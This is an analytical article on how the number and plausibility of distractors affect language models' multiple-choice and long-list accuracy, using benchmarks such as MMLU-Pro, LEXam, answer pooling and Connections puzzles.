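*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known move to longer lists, but it also changed the questions. It was designed to be a harder version of MMLU, a test of expert questions on which models had almost reached the ceiling. It raised the number of options from four to ten, partly to make lucky guesses rarer. Scores fell by 16 to 33 points, and GPT-4o, the best model tested, dropped from 88.7% to 72.6%.

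MMLU-Pro lengthened MMLU's option lists, but it also replaced many of the questions. The team ran eight small models on MMLU and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly, which took out 5,886 of 13,937. They then added science and engineering problems from other sources, which make up 43% of the final 12,032 questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Some of these were actually correct, so another model flagged suspect options and experts checked them. After the experts' deletions, 83% of the questions had the full ten options, and the average was 9.47.

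The paper doesn't test the same questions with both four and ten options, so its results can't show how much of the fall came from the longer lists. If GPT-4o either knew the answer or guessed at random, six more options on the same questions would have lowered its score by only about 2 points, to 86%. Under Luce's rule, if all the wrong options are equally attractive, the odds of a right answer with ten options are a third of the odds with four. That would have lowered GPT-4o's score to 72%, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation gives 56% for Phi-3-medium and 36% for Llama-3-8B, which scored 55.7% and 35.4%. Its results are 4 points too high for GPT-4-Turbo and 2 points too high for Gemma-7B.

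The longer lists can't explain the whole fall, and the agreement must be partly a coincidence, because removing the easy questions would have lowered the scores by itself. If GPT-4o had answered all of the removed questions correctly, its score on the rest of MMLU would have been about 80% with four options, which would account for half of the fall.

Scores without step-by-step reasoning show more clearly that something besides the number of options changed. GPT-4o fell from 87.2% to 53.5% when it had to answer directly. Going from 4 options to 10 triples the number of distractors, so a fixed-score chooser could fall no lower than 0.872³, or 66%. A score below that limit would normally prove that the longer list had changed how the model chose, but here the harder questions could explain it equally well, as could distractors from GPT-4-Turbo that were more tempting than the originals. Step-by-step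 reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on the new test and 1.5 on the old one, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the new questions need more reasoning.

Ten options have not kept scores down for long. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google has since replaced, at 89.8%, about what GPT-4o scored on the original four-option MMLU.

### Experiments that change only the list

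Some other benchmarks separate the effect of adding options from the effects of other changes, as *MMMU-Pro* (2024) does for questions that combine text and images. Their results fit different accounts of how answers are chosen, depending on the task.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared 5 options with 11 on 300 school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and found no significant difference for GPT-4o or the Llama models. This would be expected if a model works out the number and then finds it in the list. But on 300 questions from bAbI, a set of short stories that test simple reasoning, the number of options made a significant difference for every model.

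Removing an option is a clean test because it needs no new distractors. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) took five-option questions from Sri Lankan school-leaving exams and deleted one wrong option at random. Every model improved, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.0 points and GPT-4o by 5.5. If a model either knew the answer or guessed at random, its score would rise by at most 5 points, the difference between a one-in-five and a one-in-four chance, and by that much only if it knew none of the answers. The models had probably been drawn to the deleted option on some questions, although the excess over 5 points is small enough to be sampling error.

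On the audio benchmark *MMAU-Pro* (2025), adding options lowered accuracy by less than guessing alone would predict. On the same 177 questions, Audio Flamingo 3 dropped from 51.4% with three options to 37.8% with ten, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 43.5% to 38.9%. *MMAU-Pro* concludes that larger option sets with stronger distractors are substantially more challenging. But after correction for chance, both scores rise, from 27% to 31% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 15% to 32% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The most likely explanation is that many of the seven extra options were too weak to attract the models, so an even guess among ten is the wrong comparison.

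*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law-exam questions, has the largest increase, from 4 choices to 32. The last three columns below are calculated from the 4-choice scores, assuming the added choices are as tempting as the original ones.

| Model | Score, 4 choices | Score, 32 choices | Expected if it knows or guesses | Expected with bell-curve noise | Expected with equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
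| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.6% | 35.6% | 59% | 29% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 33.0% | 49% | 22% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 24.9% | 45% | 19% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 16.0% | 47% | 20% | 12% |

Accuracy fell for all four models by far more than fewer lucky guesses can explain, but by less than it would have if the wrong options had all been equally tempting. *LEXam* calls the falls steep and takes DeepSeek-V3's loss of over 40 points as a sign of significant difficulty with more complex distractors. Yet a solver with constant ability and noisy impressions of the options would have lost almost as much.

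The two DeepSeek models were about level with 4 choices but 9 points apart with 32. Two fixed-score choosers can differ in this way if one makes its errors on a few questions it has almost no chance of getting right, while the other is slightly unsure about many. The gap therefore shows that the models differ, but not that either one chose differently when given more options.

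## What goes wrong when models choose among a hundred candidates or more?

A list of a hundred candidates contains more plausible wrong answers than a short list, which would lower accuracy even if a model's score for each candidate did not change with the length of the list. Some models also start to favour candidates near the top of such long lists and miss correct answers further down. Two experiments from 2026, one by Lee and Son and one by Lin and colleagues, help separate these effects because they lengthen the list while keeping the questions the same. Neither tested people, so they cannot show that the difficulty falls only on models.

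### One faulty sentence among a hundred

Lee and Son asked five models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake in a list of otherwise correct sentences. Typical mistakes were a stray space between a noun and its particle, or a vowel replaced by one that sounds much the same. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three from Korean companies, A.X-4.0, EXAONE 4.0 and HyperCLOVAX Think.

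The researchers used the same 30 faulty sentences as targets at every list length and varied the number of correct sentences around them from 3 to 99. For each target and list length, they ran 1,000 trials, each with newly drawn distractors in a new order. They drew the distractors from two pools. The easy pool held only the shorter, simpler sentences, while the full pool added longer ones with more clauses and more constructions that writers often get wrong.

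The table's fifth column does not appear in the paper. It uses the p³³ limit from the previous section to give the lowest average accuracy that a fixed-score chooser could have with 100 options. The last column shows by how many percentage points the share of a model's answers in the first ten places exceeded the share expected from the targets' positions.

| Pool | Model | 4 options | 100 options | Fixed-score limit | Extra answers in first ten places |
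|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.98% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 0.5 |
| Easy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 84% | 0.2 |
| Easy | A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 46% | −0.1 |
| Easy | EXAONE | 99.8% | 71.4% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Easy | HyperCLOVAX | 98.9% | 80.0% | 69% | 9.1 |
| Full | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Full | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 41% | 2.5 |
| Full | A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 2% | 1.5 |
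| Full | EXAONE | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 31.2 |
| Full | HyperCLOVAX | 92.6% | 21.2% | 8% | 52.6 |

In the easy pool, three of the models lost less than 3 points. In the full pool every model lost at least 13, and HyperCLOVAX lost 71. (For Gemini 3 Pro with 100 options in the full pool, an appendix to the paper gives 82.7% instead of 85.7%, without explanation.)

In the full pool, Lee and Son's Bubble Index is 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.77 for HyperCLOVAX and 0.82 for EXAONE. If a solver's ability stayed constant and the distractors were equally tempting, the index would be 0.70 starting from HyperCLOVAX's score and 0.86 starting from EXAONE's. The longer list alone could therefore account for most of these two models' losses.

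Eight of the ten results lie above the fixed-score limit, so in those cases the fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model chose differently on the longer list. A.X-4.0 lost 32 points in the full pool, but a fixed-score chooser could have lost 87. Gemini 3 Pro's result in the easy pool is just below the limit, but this means little because the model made only about 6 errors in 30,000 four-option trials, and 3 or 4 more would have closed the gap.

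EXAONE's result in the easy pool is the clear exception. The p³³ limit assumes a pool much larger than the longest list, and this pool had only about 375 sentences, but a cruder calculation works without that assumption. In the four-option lists, EXAONE failed against 0.17% of the groups of three distractors, and a 100-option list contains 33 such groups. A fixed-score chooser with the same failure rate would therefore fail on at most 33 × 0.17%, or 5.6%, of the long lists, even if no list contained more than one group that it failed against. EXAONE failed on 28.6% of them, so the longer list must have changed how it chose.

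HyperCLOVAX may be another exception. In the full pool, it scored about 52% with 50 options. When the number of distractors doubled, it scored 21%, below the minimum of about 27% (0.52²) expected of a fixed-score chooser. This case is less certain because the pool's limited size lowers that minimum slightly and the sampling error may be larger than it looks. The researchers reused the same random draws for all 30 targets, and the resulting positions were surprisingly uneven. Gemini 3 Pro found 99% of the errors in the easy pool but chose one of the first 20 places only 12% of the time, although an even spread would give 20%.

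### Answers crowd towards the top of the list

The positions of the models' answers are stronger evidence than their accuracy that they don't choose by giving each sentence a fixed score. In the full pool, 71% of HyperCLOVAX's answers came from the first 20 places of a 100-sentence list and only 2% from the last 20. EXAONE showed the same tendency less strongly. Because the order was random, a model that gave each sentence a fixed score would choose about equally often from every part of the list.

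In the easy pool, EXAONE's answers were not concentrated in the first ten positions, but its accuracy still fell by about 6 points with each tenth of the list that the target moved down. If the decline was steady, EXAONE found nearly every error in the first tenth of the list and fewer than half of those in the last. This fits the calculation above, which also ruled out a fixed-score chooser.

Lin and colleagues found a similar preference in other models and tasks. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families lists of 5 to 160 candidates. The tasks included picking the passage that helps to answer a question, from HotpotQA, and picking a patient's diagnosis, from the MIMIC collection of hospital records. When the lists grew from 5 to 160 candidates, accuracy on 1,000 HotpotQA questions fell from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from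 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini.

On the diagnosis task, the researchers extended the list to 640 candidates and added a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which scored 98.5% with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. The three smaller models scored between about 0% and 9% with 640. Under the bell-curve account from the previous section, a solver starting at 98.5% would score about 84% with 160 candidates and 72% with 640. Under the equal-rivals account, it would score 62% and 29%. GPT-5.4's scores fell between the two predictions at both sizes, so its accuracy alone is no evidence that it chose differently on longer lists.

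The smaller models favored candidates near the start of the list. With 160 possible diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B chose one from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Lin and colleagues also numbered the candidates in reverse, to test whether the models were favoring low numbers rather than early positions. The models still favored the candidates that came first, which now had the highest numbers.

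Another experiment tested whether a correct answer placed late in the list could outscore a distractor the model already favoured. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a list without the correct answer and noted which distractor it scored highest. Then they inserted the correct answer at different places in the list. The later it appeared, the more often the model still favoured the same distractor.

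Models may favour the top of a list partly because they read from left to right. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two kinds of model to recall lists. A network that processed the list in order strongly favoured the beginning, while T5, which reads the whole input in both directions, did not. But most chat models read from left to right, and they still differ widely in how much they favour the top. A.X-4.0 was slightly better at finding errors late in the list, improving by about 3 points with each tenth of the list.

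Newer models also vary in how much a candidate's position in the list affects their choices. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) moved the correct tool from first to tenth place in lists of ten software tools. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a model designed for making choices, dropped from 80% to 67%, whereas two similar models, Jev and Liquid d1, gained 2 and 4 points. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026), models picked promising steels from a list of about 300. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 places, while Gemma 4 31B chose from much more of the list.

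### Is the longer prompt to blame?

Adding candidates also lengthens the input, and some models do worse on long inputs regardless of content. Both research teams tried to rule out length as the cause by adding irrelevant text without adding candidates.

Lee and Son padded the prompts, before or after the question, with Korean prose about astronomy, an English version of it, rows of symbols or a meaningless numbered list. This brought even the four-option prompts to between about 1,900 and 2,900 tokens (the fragments of text that models read). An unpadded 100-option prompt had about 2,400 tokens in the easy pool and 3,100 in the full one. The general pattern of accuracy barely changed, and they conclude that telling the candidates apart is the main difficulty.

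HyperCLOVAX was an exception. With 100 options from the easy pool, padding with the English astronomy text lowered its score by up to 48 points, while the meaningless Korean list lowered it by at most 2. The padding's content therefore mattered more than its length. For this model, irrelevant text can lower the score as much as dozens of extra candidates.

The padding in Lin and colleagues' test was too short to settle whether prompt length explains the fall in accuracy. They added up to 7,520 tokens, but a prompt with 160 candidates has about 14,400 tokens in HotpotQA and about 18,600 in the diagnosis task. Within the range they tested, Llama-3.1-8B lost no accuracy on HotpotQA but lost 8.5 points on diagnosis. Their task of classifying scientific papers gives better evidence. Its options were so short that all 160 fitted in about 1,400 tokens, far fewer than current models routinely handle,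 yet accuracy still fell as candidates were added.

Two studies of longer inputs disagree about how much length matters. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence giving a secret code in up to 32,000 tokens of text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, found the code at least 96% of the time. With the same amount of filler made of similar sentences about secret codes, some contradicting the right one, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

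Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put up to 30,000 spaces between a problem's background and its question. On MMLU questions, GPT-4o lost 1 point, but Claude 3.5 lost 68. Some models also did worse when the researchers hid the filler from them completely, leaving only a gap in the position numbering.

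Liu argues that such a gap is itself a problem because training never includes one. In the secret-code task, hidden filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, but the same filler didn't lower it when left visible. This weakens the evidence from hidden text, but it doesn't explain the harm from visible blank spaces, which Liu also found on MMLU.

The two results may differ because the tasks are different. Finding a sentence in neutral text is easy however long the text is, but reasoning about a problem across a long stretch of text may not be. Choosing from a list is more like finding a sentence, except that the surrounding text is full of similar candidates.

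Even so, competition may not explain the whole loss. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on questions with one useful passage and 19 close competitors. Phi-2 gave the exact answer 52.5% of the time when it saw only the useful passage and 24.5% when it saw all 20. Replacing 15 of the competitors with less relevant passages of the same length raised its accuracy to only 30.5%. The four remaining competitors and the extra text could both have contributed to the remaining loss.

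### Does confidence in the correct answer collapse?

As the previous section noted, the correct answer's log probability can drop on a longer list even for a fixed-score chooser. Lin and colleagues also measured the gold margin, which is the correct answer's log probability minus the strongest distractor's. This margin shrank as the lists grew and sometimes became negative, a pattern they call "gold-margin collapse".

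A model whose raw score for each candidate doesn't depend on the other candidates could also produce this pattern. Suppose it always gives the target a raw score of 3, while its raw scores for distractors vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The strongest of 4 distractors then averages about 1.0, and the strongest of 159 averages about 2.7. The target's average margin over the strongest distractor shrinks from about 2.0 to 0.3, even though its own raw score is still 3.

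Converting these raw scores to probabilities makes it look as if accuracy falls because the target's score does. With 155 extra distractors taking a share of the probability, the target's log probability drops from about −0.3 to −2.6. The strongest distractor's log probability drops only from about −2.3 to −3.0, because the strongest distractor among 160 candidates has a higher raw score, which partly offsets the extra sharing. If the chooser always picks the highest score, its accuracy falls from 99% to 81%.

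When the number of candidates rose from 5 to 160, one model's average probability for the correct answer fell from 0.88 to 0.44, while the strongest distractor's rose from 0.11 to 0.22. If the distractors' combined weight had grown in proportion to their number, the correct answer's probability would have fallen to about 0.16, so the models' decline was not especially steep by comparison.

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model in which distractor scores are independent and follow a bell curve. They proved that to keep accuracy constant as the number of distractors N grows, the target's advantage must grow roughly in line with √(2 log N). This growth is slow, but it means that any fixed advantage eventually becomes too small.

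A better test of whether confidence weakens would track the target and the same four distractors as others are added to the list. For a fixed-score chooser, the difference between the target's score and any one of those four would stay constant, because the shared total cancels out. Lin and colleagues compare the target with the strongest distractor at each list size, so their margin could shrink either because confidence weakens or because longer lists tend to contain a stronger top distractor. Their experiments on position don't have this ambiguity.

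### What smaller contests recover

If a model can recognise the correct answer but misses it in a long list, a different procedure should help. Lin and colleagues tried two. In the first, they split the list into small groups, asked the model to pick a winner from each, and repeated this with the winners until one candidate remained. In the second, they asked the model to pick from the full list in several different orders, then to choose among its picks.

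The paper reports gains of about 20 points with 160 candidates on both HotpotQA and diagnosis. In a detailed comparison on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.5% in a single pass, 71.0% with small groups and 76.5% with reshuffling. The reshuffling figure is doubtful because the method averaged only 54.4%, below the single-pass score, when the researchers repeated it with five sets of random orders. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

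If a model gave each candidate a fixed score and always picked the highest, neither method would help, because reordering or grouping the candidates wouldn't change which one scored highest. Lin and colleagues describe the model as taking the most probable candidate each time, so chance should play little part. The gain from small groups therefore supports the evidence from candidates' positions that Llama-3.1-8B judged candidates differently in a long list.

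It also suggests that the model was better at judging passages than its single-pass score showed. On at least 13% of the questions, it could recognise the right passage among a few others but did not choose it from the full list. The score with small groups is therefore more useful for finding out whether a model can judge passages, while the single-pass score is more useful for deciding whether to give the model a list of 160 tools and accept its first choice.

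Llama-3.1-8B scored 71% when the candidates were split into small groups, compared with 95% when it had only five candidates. The method took 42 requests per question, which matches four rounds with groups of five: 32 contests, then 7, then 2, then a final. A target with a 95% chance of winning each round would survive all four about 82% of the time. The actual score is lower, probably because later rounds contain only winners. A target that loses early also cannot return, and groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones.

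Splitting the list can also make choices worse. Demir and colleagues asked models to find the best material in a collection by picking one at a time to test, and compared choosing from the full list with holding contests in groups of up to 20 candidates. When Gemma 4 31B searched 921 alloys for the one with the strongest effect on reflected light, contests cut the average number of tests it needed from 31 to 13. When it searched the same alloys for resistance to demagnetisation, contests raised the average from 210 to 390. A useful choice for that property may depend on seeing the range of alloys still untested, which the model can't see in a group of 20.

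Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off in general terms in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*. Splitting the input helps when a model's errors grow quickly with input length and each part makes sense on its own, but it hurts when the answer depends on connections between the parts. Splitting should work well for finding a faulty sentence, since each sentence is right or wrong regardless of the others.

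Training can also make a language model better at choosing from a long list in a single pass. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) compared ranking a full list of passages at once with working through it in overlapping sections. After suitable training, the model that ranked the full list did better.

### Neither experiment tested people

Lee and Son took their answer key from three automatic spell-checkers, keeping a sentence only when all three agreed. The three checkers together would therefore score 100% on a list of any length, because they check each sentence separately. The key is consistent, but it doesn't show how well Korean readers would do.

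The items may not be easy for people even in short lists. The researchers built them around words and constructions that Korean writers often get wrong, and a reader who makes the same mistake may not notice it. A hundred sentences also take much longer to read than four, and readers' attention may slip. Testing people on Lin and colleagues' diagnosis task would require participants with medical training.

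Without human scores, it is impossible to tell whether the longer lists widened the gap between people and models. A.X-4.0 lost 32 points in the full pool, so the gap would narrow if Korean readers lost more than that.

A comparison with people would also have to specify what procedure people and models may use. A person looking for a faulty sentence would probably check the sentences one at a time and mark any that looked suspicious, which is closer to the small contests than to a single pass. Testing models both ways would show how much of any gap comes from the difference in procedure.

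## Does the number of distractors matter, or which distractors they are?

How plausible the distractors are usually matters more than how many there are, although a very large number also does harm. The results from the hundred-sentence lists suggest this, since lengthening the lists did much more harm when the pool included longer, trickier sentences. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* by keeping the list at 20 options and replacing the plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones, which raised five models' average score from 60% to 84%. It is harder to tell whether plausible distractors affect models more than people, because none of the experiments in this section tested people on both the easier and the harder version.

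### Five questions that share one list

The 20-option lists come from answer pooling, which makes an existing multiple-choice test harder without any new writing. For example, a test might have five questions about the same passage, each with four options. Normally the solver answers each question from its own four options. In the pooled version, the solver sees all five questions and one shuffled list of all 20 options, and must match each question to a different option.

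Guessing becomes almost useless. On the ordinary test, a random guesser gets all five questions right one time in 4⁵, or 1,024. In the pooled version, there are 20 options for the first question, 19 for the next, and so on:

20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480

The guesser now has one chance in about 1.9 million. For a single question, the chance level falls from 25% to 5%.

Eltahir and colleagues applied the method to QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on long articles. They first removed the half of the questions that at least two of three models could answer without the article. All 11 text models did worse on the pooled version. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest, dropped from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest, dropped from 70.4% to 46.7%. The gap between them grew from 25 points to 46.

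The models mostly kept the same order. The rank correlation between ordinary and pooled scores, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.97 on QuALITY and at least 0.87 on the other text benchmarks. It was lower on image and video benchmarks, between 0.65 and 0.82. For example, InternVL3-8B went from fourth of nine models to last on MMMU-Pro.

The 16 options added to each question were weak distractors. If each had been as tempting as the question's own distractors, Luce's rule would have predicted scores of 77% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27% for Qwen2.5-7B, far below their actual scores. By the same rule, the 16 options together were about as tempting as two more of the question's own distractors for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five more for Qwen2.5-7B. The models' choices confirm this, since 82% to 97% of them came from the question's own four options, which made up a fifth of the list.

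### What is elimination credit?

Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between a model's ordinary score and its pooled score its *elimination credit*. Suppose a question asks why a ship turned back, and the options are a storm, a mutiny, a fever and a shortage of water. A solver who doesn't know the reason, but knows that the story has no mutiny, fever or water shortage, can still choose the storm. The pooled list also contains correct answers to other questions about the story, such as "a letter from her sister" and "the lighthouse had gone dark", so ruling out those three options no longer leaves only the storm. A solver who remembers that the ship turned back because of the storm can answer correctly from either list.

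On this reading, Qwen2.5-7B got 24 points of its ordinary score from elimination, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got only 3. "Credit" is a slightly unfair word, since a solver has to understand some of the story to know that it contains no mutiny. Elimination also can't fully explain Qwen2.5-7B's result, because at most 18% of its choices went to other questions' options, yet it lost nearly 24 points. It must also have picked wrong options from the question's own four more often than before, by at least 5 or 6 points. Perhaps it had already used the right option on another question, or it does worse when it has to answer five questions at once.

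The reading also holds only if no other option in the pool correctly answers the question. QuALITY's writers checked each question only against its own distractors. Eltahir and colleagues therefore showed three models each question with its official answer and asked whether any other option in the pool was also fully correct. At least two of the three models named such an option for 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%). That is more than twice the 3 points that Gemini 3.8 Flash lost, so ambiguous questions could account for all of its elimination credit, but only a small part of Qwen2.5-7B's.

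### Twenty options that don't compete

A pooled prompt is longer than an ordinary one and requires five answers at once, so the loss might have come from the format. To test this, Eltahir and colleagues replaced every wrong option with the correct answer to a question from another group, keeping the questions, instructions and list length the same. Every text model scored at least as well as on the ordinary four-option test. The table gives averages for five models on QuALITY and seven on MMMU-Pro, where three ten-option questions share a list of 30.

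| Version | QuALITY | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 75.8% | 39.5% |
| Pooled, with the original wrong options | 59.6% | 27.7% |
| Pooled, with unrelated wrong options | 84.2% | 79.8% |

The last two rows show that it matters which distractors are used. Changing the options without changing their number moved the average by 25 points on QuALITY and by 52 on MMMU-Pro. A longer list can even be easier than a shorter one. When Eltahir and colleagues kept only three of the nine wrong options for each MMMU-Pro question, the pooled list had 12 options, and models did better on it than on the ordinary ten-option questions.

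The control doesn't establish Eltahir and colleagues' further conclusion that reading and matching a long list doesn't reduce accuracy. The control removed each question's own three distractors, which should have made it much easier than the ordinary test, yet Qwen2.5-7B still missed 24% of the questions. The easier options could have offset a real loss of accuracy from the longer format. A cleaner control would keep the question's own distractors and add 16 unrelated options.

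In another experiment that comes close to that, they pooled questions about different passages, so that each question kept its own distractors but the other options on the list were about something else. On RACE, a reading test from English exams for Chinese pupils, five models averaged 89.1% on ordinary questions, 71.6% when the pooled questions shared a passage, and 77.5% when they didn't. Using different passages recovered only a third of the loss. The rest may come from the longer list and more complicated task, although the prompt also had to hold four passages instead of one, which can lower accuracy by itself. On QuALITY, with five long articles in a prompt, the average fell to 38.7%.

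Adding more options of the same kind had a fairly small effect on accuracy. When the groups on QuALITY grew from three questions to six, the pool doubled from 12 options to 24, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy per question fell from 69.5% to 63.9%. The share of groups it got entirely right fell much further, from 35% to 9%, but most of that drop is because a group of six has more questions to get right. If the answers were independent, three at 69.5% accuracy would all be right 34% of the time, and six at 63.9% would all be right only 7% of the time.

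### One more wrong candidate at a time

On *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of images and videos, adding candidates lowered a model's score just as much as equal competition among them predicts, until an apparently weak candidate was added. The benchmark shows a model a picture or clip with several short chains of events, such as "the wind lifts the kite, the string pulls tight, the boy leans back". Only one chain fits. The others mention something that isn't there or link events in a way that makes no sense.

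They varied the number of chains on 500 items for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table adds chance-corrected scores and the scores that Luce's rule predicts from the two-candidate result if all wrong chains are equally tempting.

| Candidates | Score | Chance | Corrected score | Predicted with equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.4% | 50% | 37% | (starting point) |
| 3 | 52.1% | 33% | 28% | 52.0% |
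| 4 | 42.3% | 25% | 23% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 20% | 27% | 35.1% |

The raw score drops by 27 points, but the corrected score drops by only 10. The predictions for three and four candidates are almost exact, so nothing suggests that the model became worse at judging a chain. With five candidates, it beat the prediction by more than sampling error would easily explain.

Chen and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as saturation and recommend four candidates as the most efficient number. A simpler explanation is that the fifth chain was often easy to dismiss. If so, a more tempting one would have lowered the score further, and the best number of candidates depends on how many good distractors are available.

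People scored 88% on the simpler image items, 80% on the harder ones and 83% on the videos, but Chen and colleagues don't break these scores down by the number of candidates. Close distractors that are definitely wrong are also hard to write. In their checks, annotators threw out 12.4% of the visually correct chains because a distractor could also have been right.

### Changing number and similarity separately

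In answer pooling, the wrong options become more numerous and more plausible at the same time. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, varied the two separately. Their distractors are irrelevant material rather than answer options. The model reads a set of complete problems, then sees the question from one of them again and has to answer only that question.

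The researchers used three kinds of problem. In the arithmetic problems, someone gains and loses objects, and the model calculates how many are left. In the chain problems, one invented substance turns into another through five steps, and the model names the first substance. In the code problems, the model gets pairs such as "nevada : ho, las vegas : !ho", works out that the rule puts an exclamation mark in front, and applies that rule to a new pair. The table gives average accuracy for five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 problems of each kind, when the distractors had little in common with the target.

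| Problems in the prompt | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.3% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 75.3% |
| Chains | 93.3% | 96.2% | 93.8% | 90.8% | 78.6% |
| Codes | 75.5% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 38.3% | not tested |

Adding up to 19 irrelevant problems barely affected scores on arithmetic or chains, but adding 49 lowered them by about 14 points each. Scores on the codes fell from the first few irrelevant problems onwards, because each one demonstrates a different rule the model might follow.

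Gupta and colleagues then kept the number of problems fixed and made the distractors similar to the target. A target about Julia's scones might now come with problems about Julia's cookies. With ten problems in the prompt, arithmetic accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.7%. This 8.1-point drop, from making nine distractors similar, was larger than the 1-point drop from adding ten dissimilar distractors but smaller than the 12.5-point drop from adding forty.

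On chains, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.8% with similar distractors. The question names a substance that appears in only one chain, so the model can find the right chain even when the others closely resemble it. Similarity lowers accuracy when it affects the feature the solver needs to tell the target from the rest.

The largest effect was on codes, where accuracy with five problems fell from 52.3% to 21.0%. This result is doubtful because the similar versions seem to have no determinate answer. When the distractors are about animals or colours, a solver can infer that a question about a state and a city follows the rule in the state-and-city examples. The similar distractors use the same kind of pair with a different rule, and the instructions tell the model to ignore the labels that number the problems, so nothing shows which of the five sets of examples applies. A solver that followed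 one of them at random would be right 20% of the time, close to the models' 21.0%, and people would probably do no better.

The researchers also tested larger models on real documents, where the number of distractors mattered a great deal. The models had to find and quote a clause from a contract passage, and the score measured how much their quote overlapped with the correct words. GPT-5 scored 68.5 with only the right passage. Its score fell to 61.1 when 4 random passages from other contracts were added, 49.5 with 19, and 40.8 with 49. With 4 similar passages instead, it scored 50.1, about the same as with 19 random ones.

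GPT-5 was the extreme case. Across four models, adding 49 random passages lowered the average score from 74.4 to 47.5, and replacing them with similar passages lowered it by another 10 points. On questions about scientific papers, adding six dissimilar papers lowered the average from 45.7 to 23.7, and replacing them with similar papers lowered it by only 3 more points.

These results don't isolate the effect of the number of distractors either. Adding six whole papers makes the prompt much longer, and some of the loss may come from length alone. In the contracts, some random passages may have contained a second correct answer, such as another clause about governing law, and this becomes more likely as more passages are added. Gupta and colleagues excluded passages with the same type of clause as the target when choosing similar passages, but they describe no such precaution for the random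 ones.

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, varied the share of irrelevant statements, or distractors, in logic puzzles of a given length. Each statement changes what some people are wearing, eating or listening to, and the final question concerns one person. Across 22 reasoning models, the total number of statements mattered most. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the share of distractors increased, so more distractors didn't always make a puzzle harder. At a fixed length, each extra distractor removes a step that the solver would have had to follow.

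Gupta and colleagues did not test people. They expect similar distractors to cause human errors too, and they leave a matched human study to future work. Anyone would find the contracts and papers tiring to read, but on the arithmetic a person could look for the word "scones" and ignore the rest, so a gap between models and people would be more informative there.

### When the wrong groups look right

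In some word puzzles, the distractors are the correct answers to other parts of the same puzzle. The British quiz show *Only Connect* and the *New York Times* game Connections both give the solver 16 words to sort into four groups of four. The setters choose words that seem to form other groups as well. One Connections puzzle, which Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, use as an example, has this solution:

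- conformists: followers, lemmings, puppets, sheep
- shares in a company: equity, options, shares, stocks
- US cities: Billings, Buffalo, Mobile, Phoenix
- meanings of "digs": apartment, insults, likes, shovels

*Followers*, *likes*, *shares* and *insults* seem to form a group of things found on social media. A solver who commits to that group has taken one word from the conformists, one from the company shares and two from the meanings of "digs", so only the cities group can still be completed correctly. *Sheep*, *lemmings* and *buffalo* also suggest a false group of animals, and *phoenix* could arguably be the fourth.

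Random guessing explains none of the scores on these puzzles, because there are 2,627,625 ways to sort 16 words into four groups of four. Adding a false group doesn't change the number of words, so any extra difficulty must come from how the words relate to each other.

Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, collected 618 puzzles from *Only Connect*, along with the results of the contestants who attempted them on television. The contestants solved 285 (58%) of the 494 test puzzles, while GPT-4 solved at most 7 (1.4%). The contestants also found 71% of the individual groups, compared with 14% for GPT-4.

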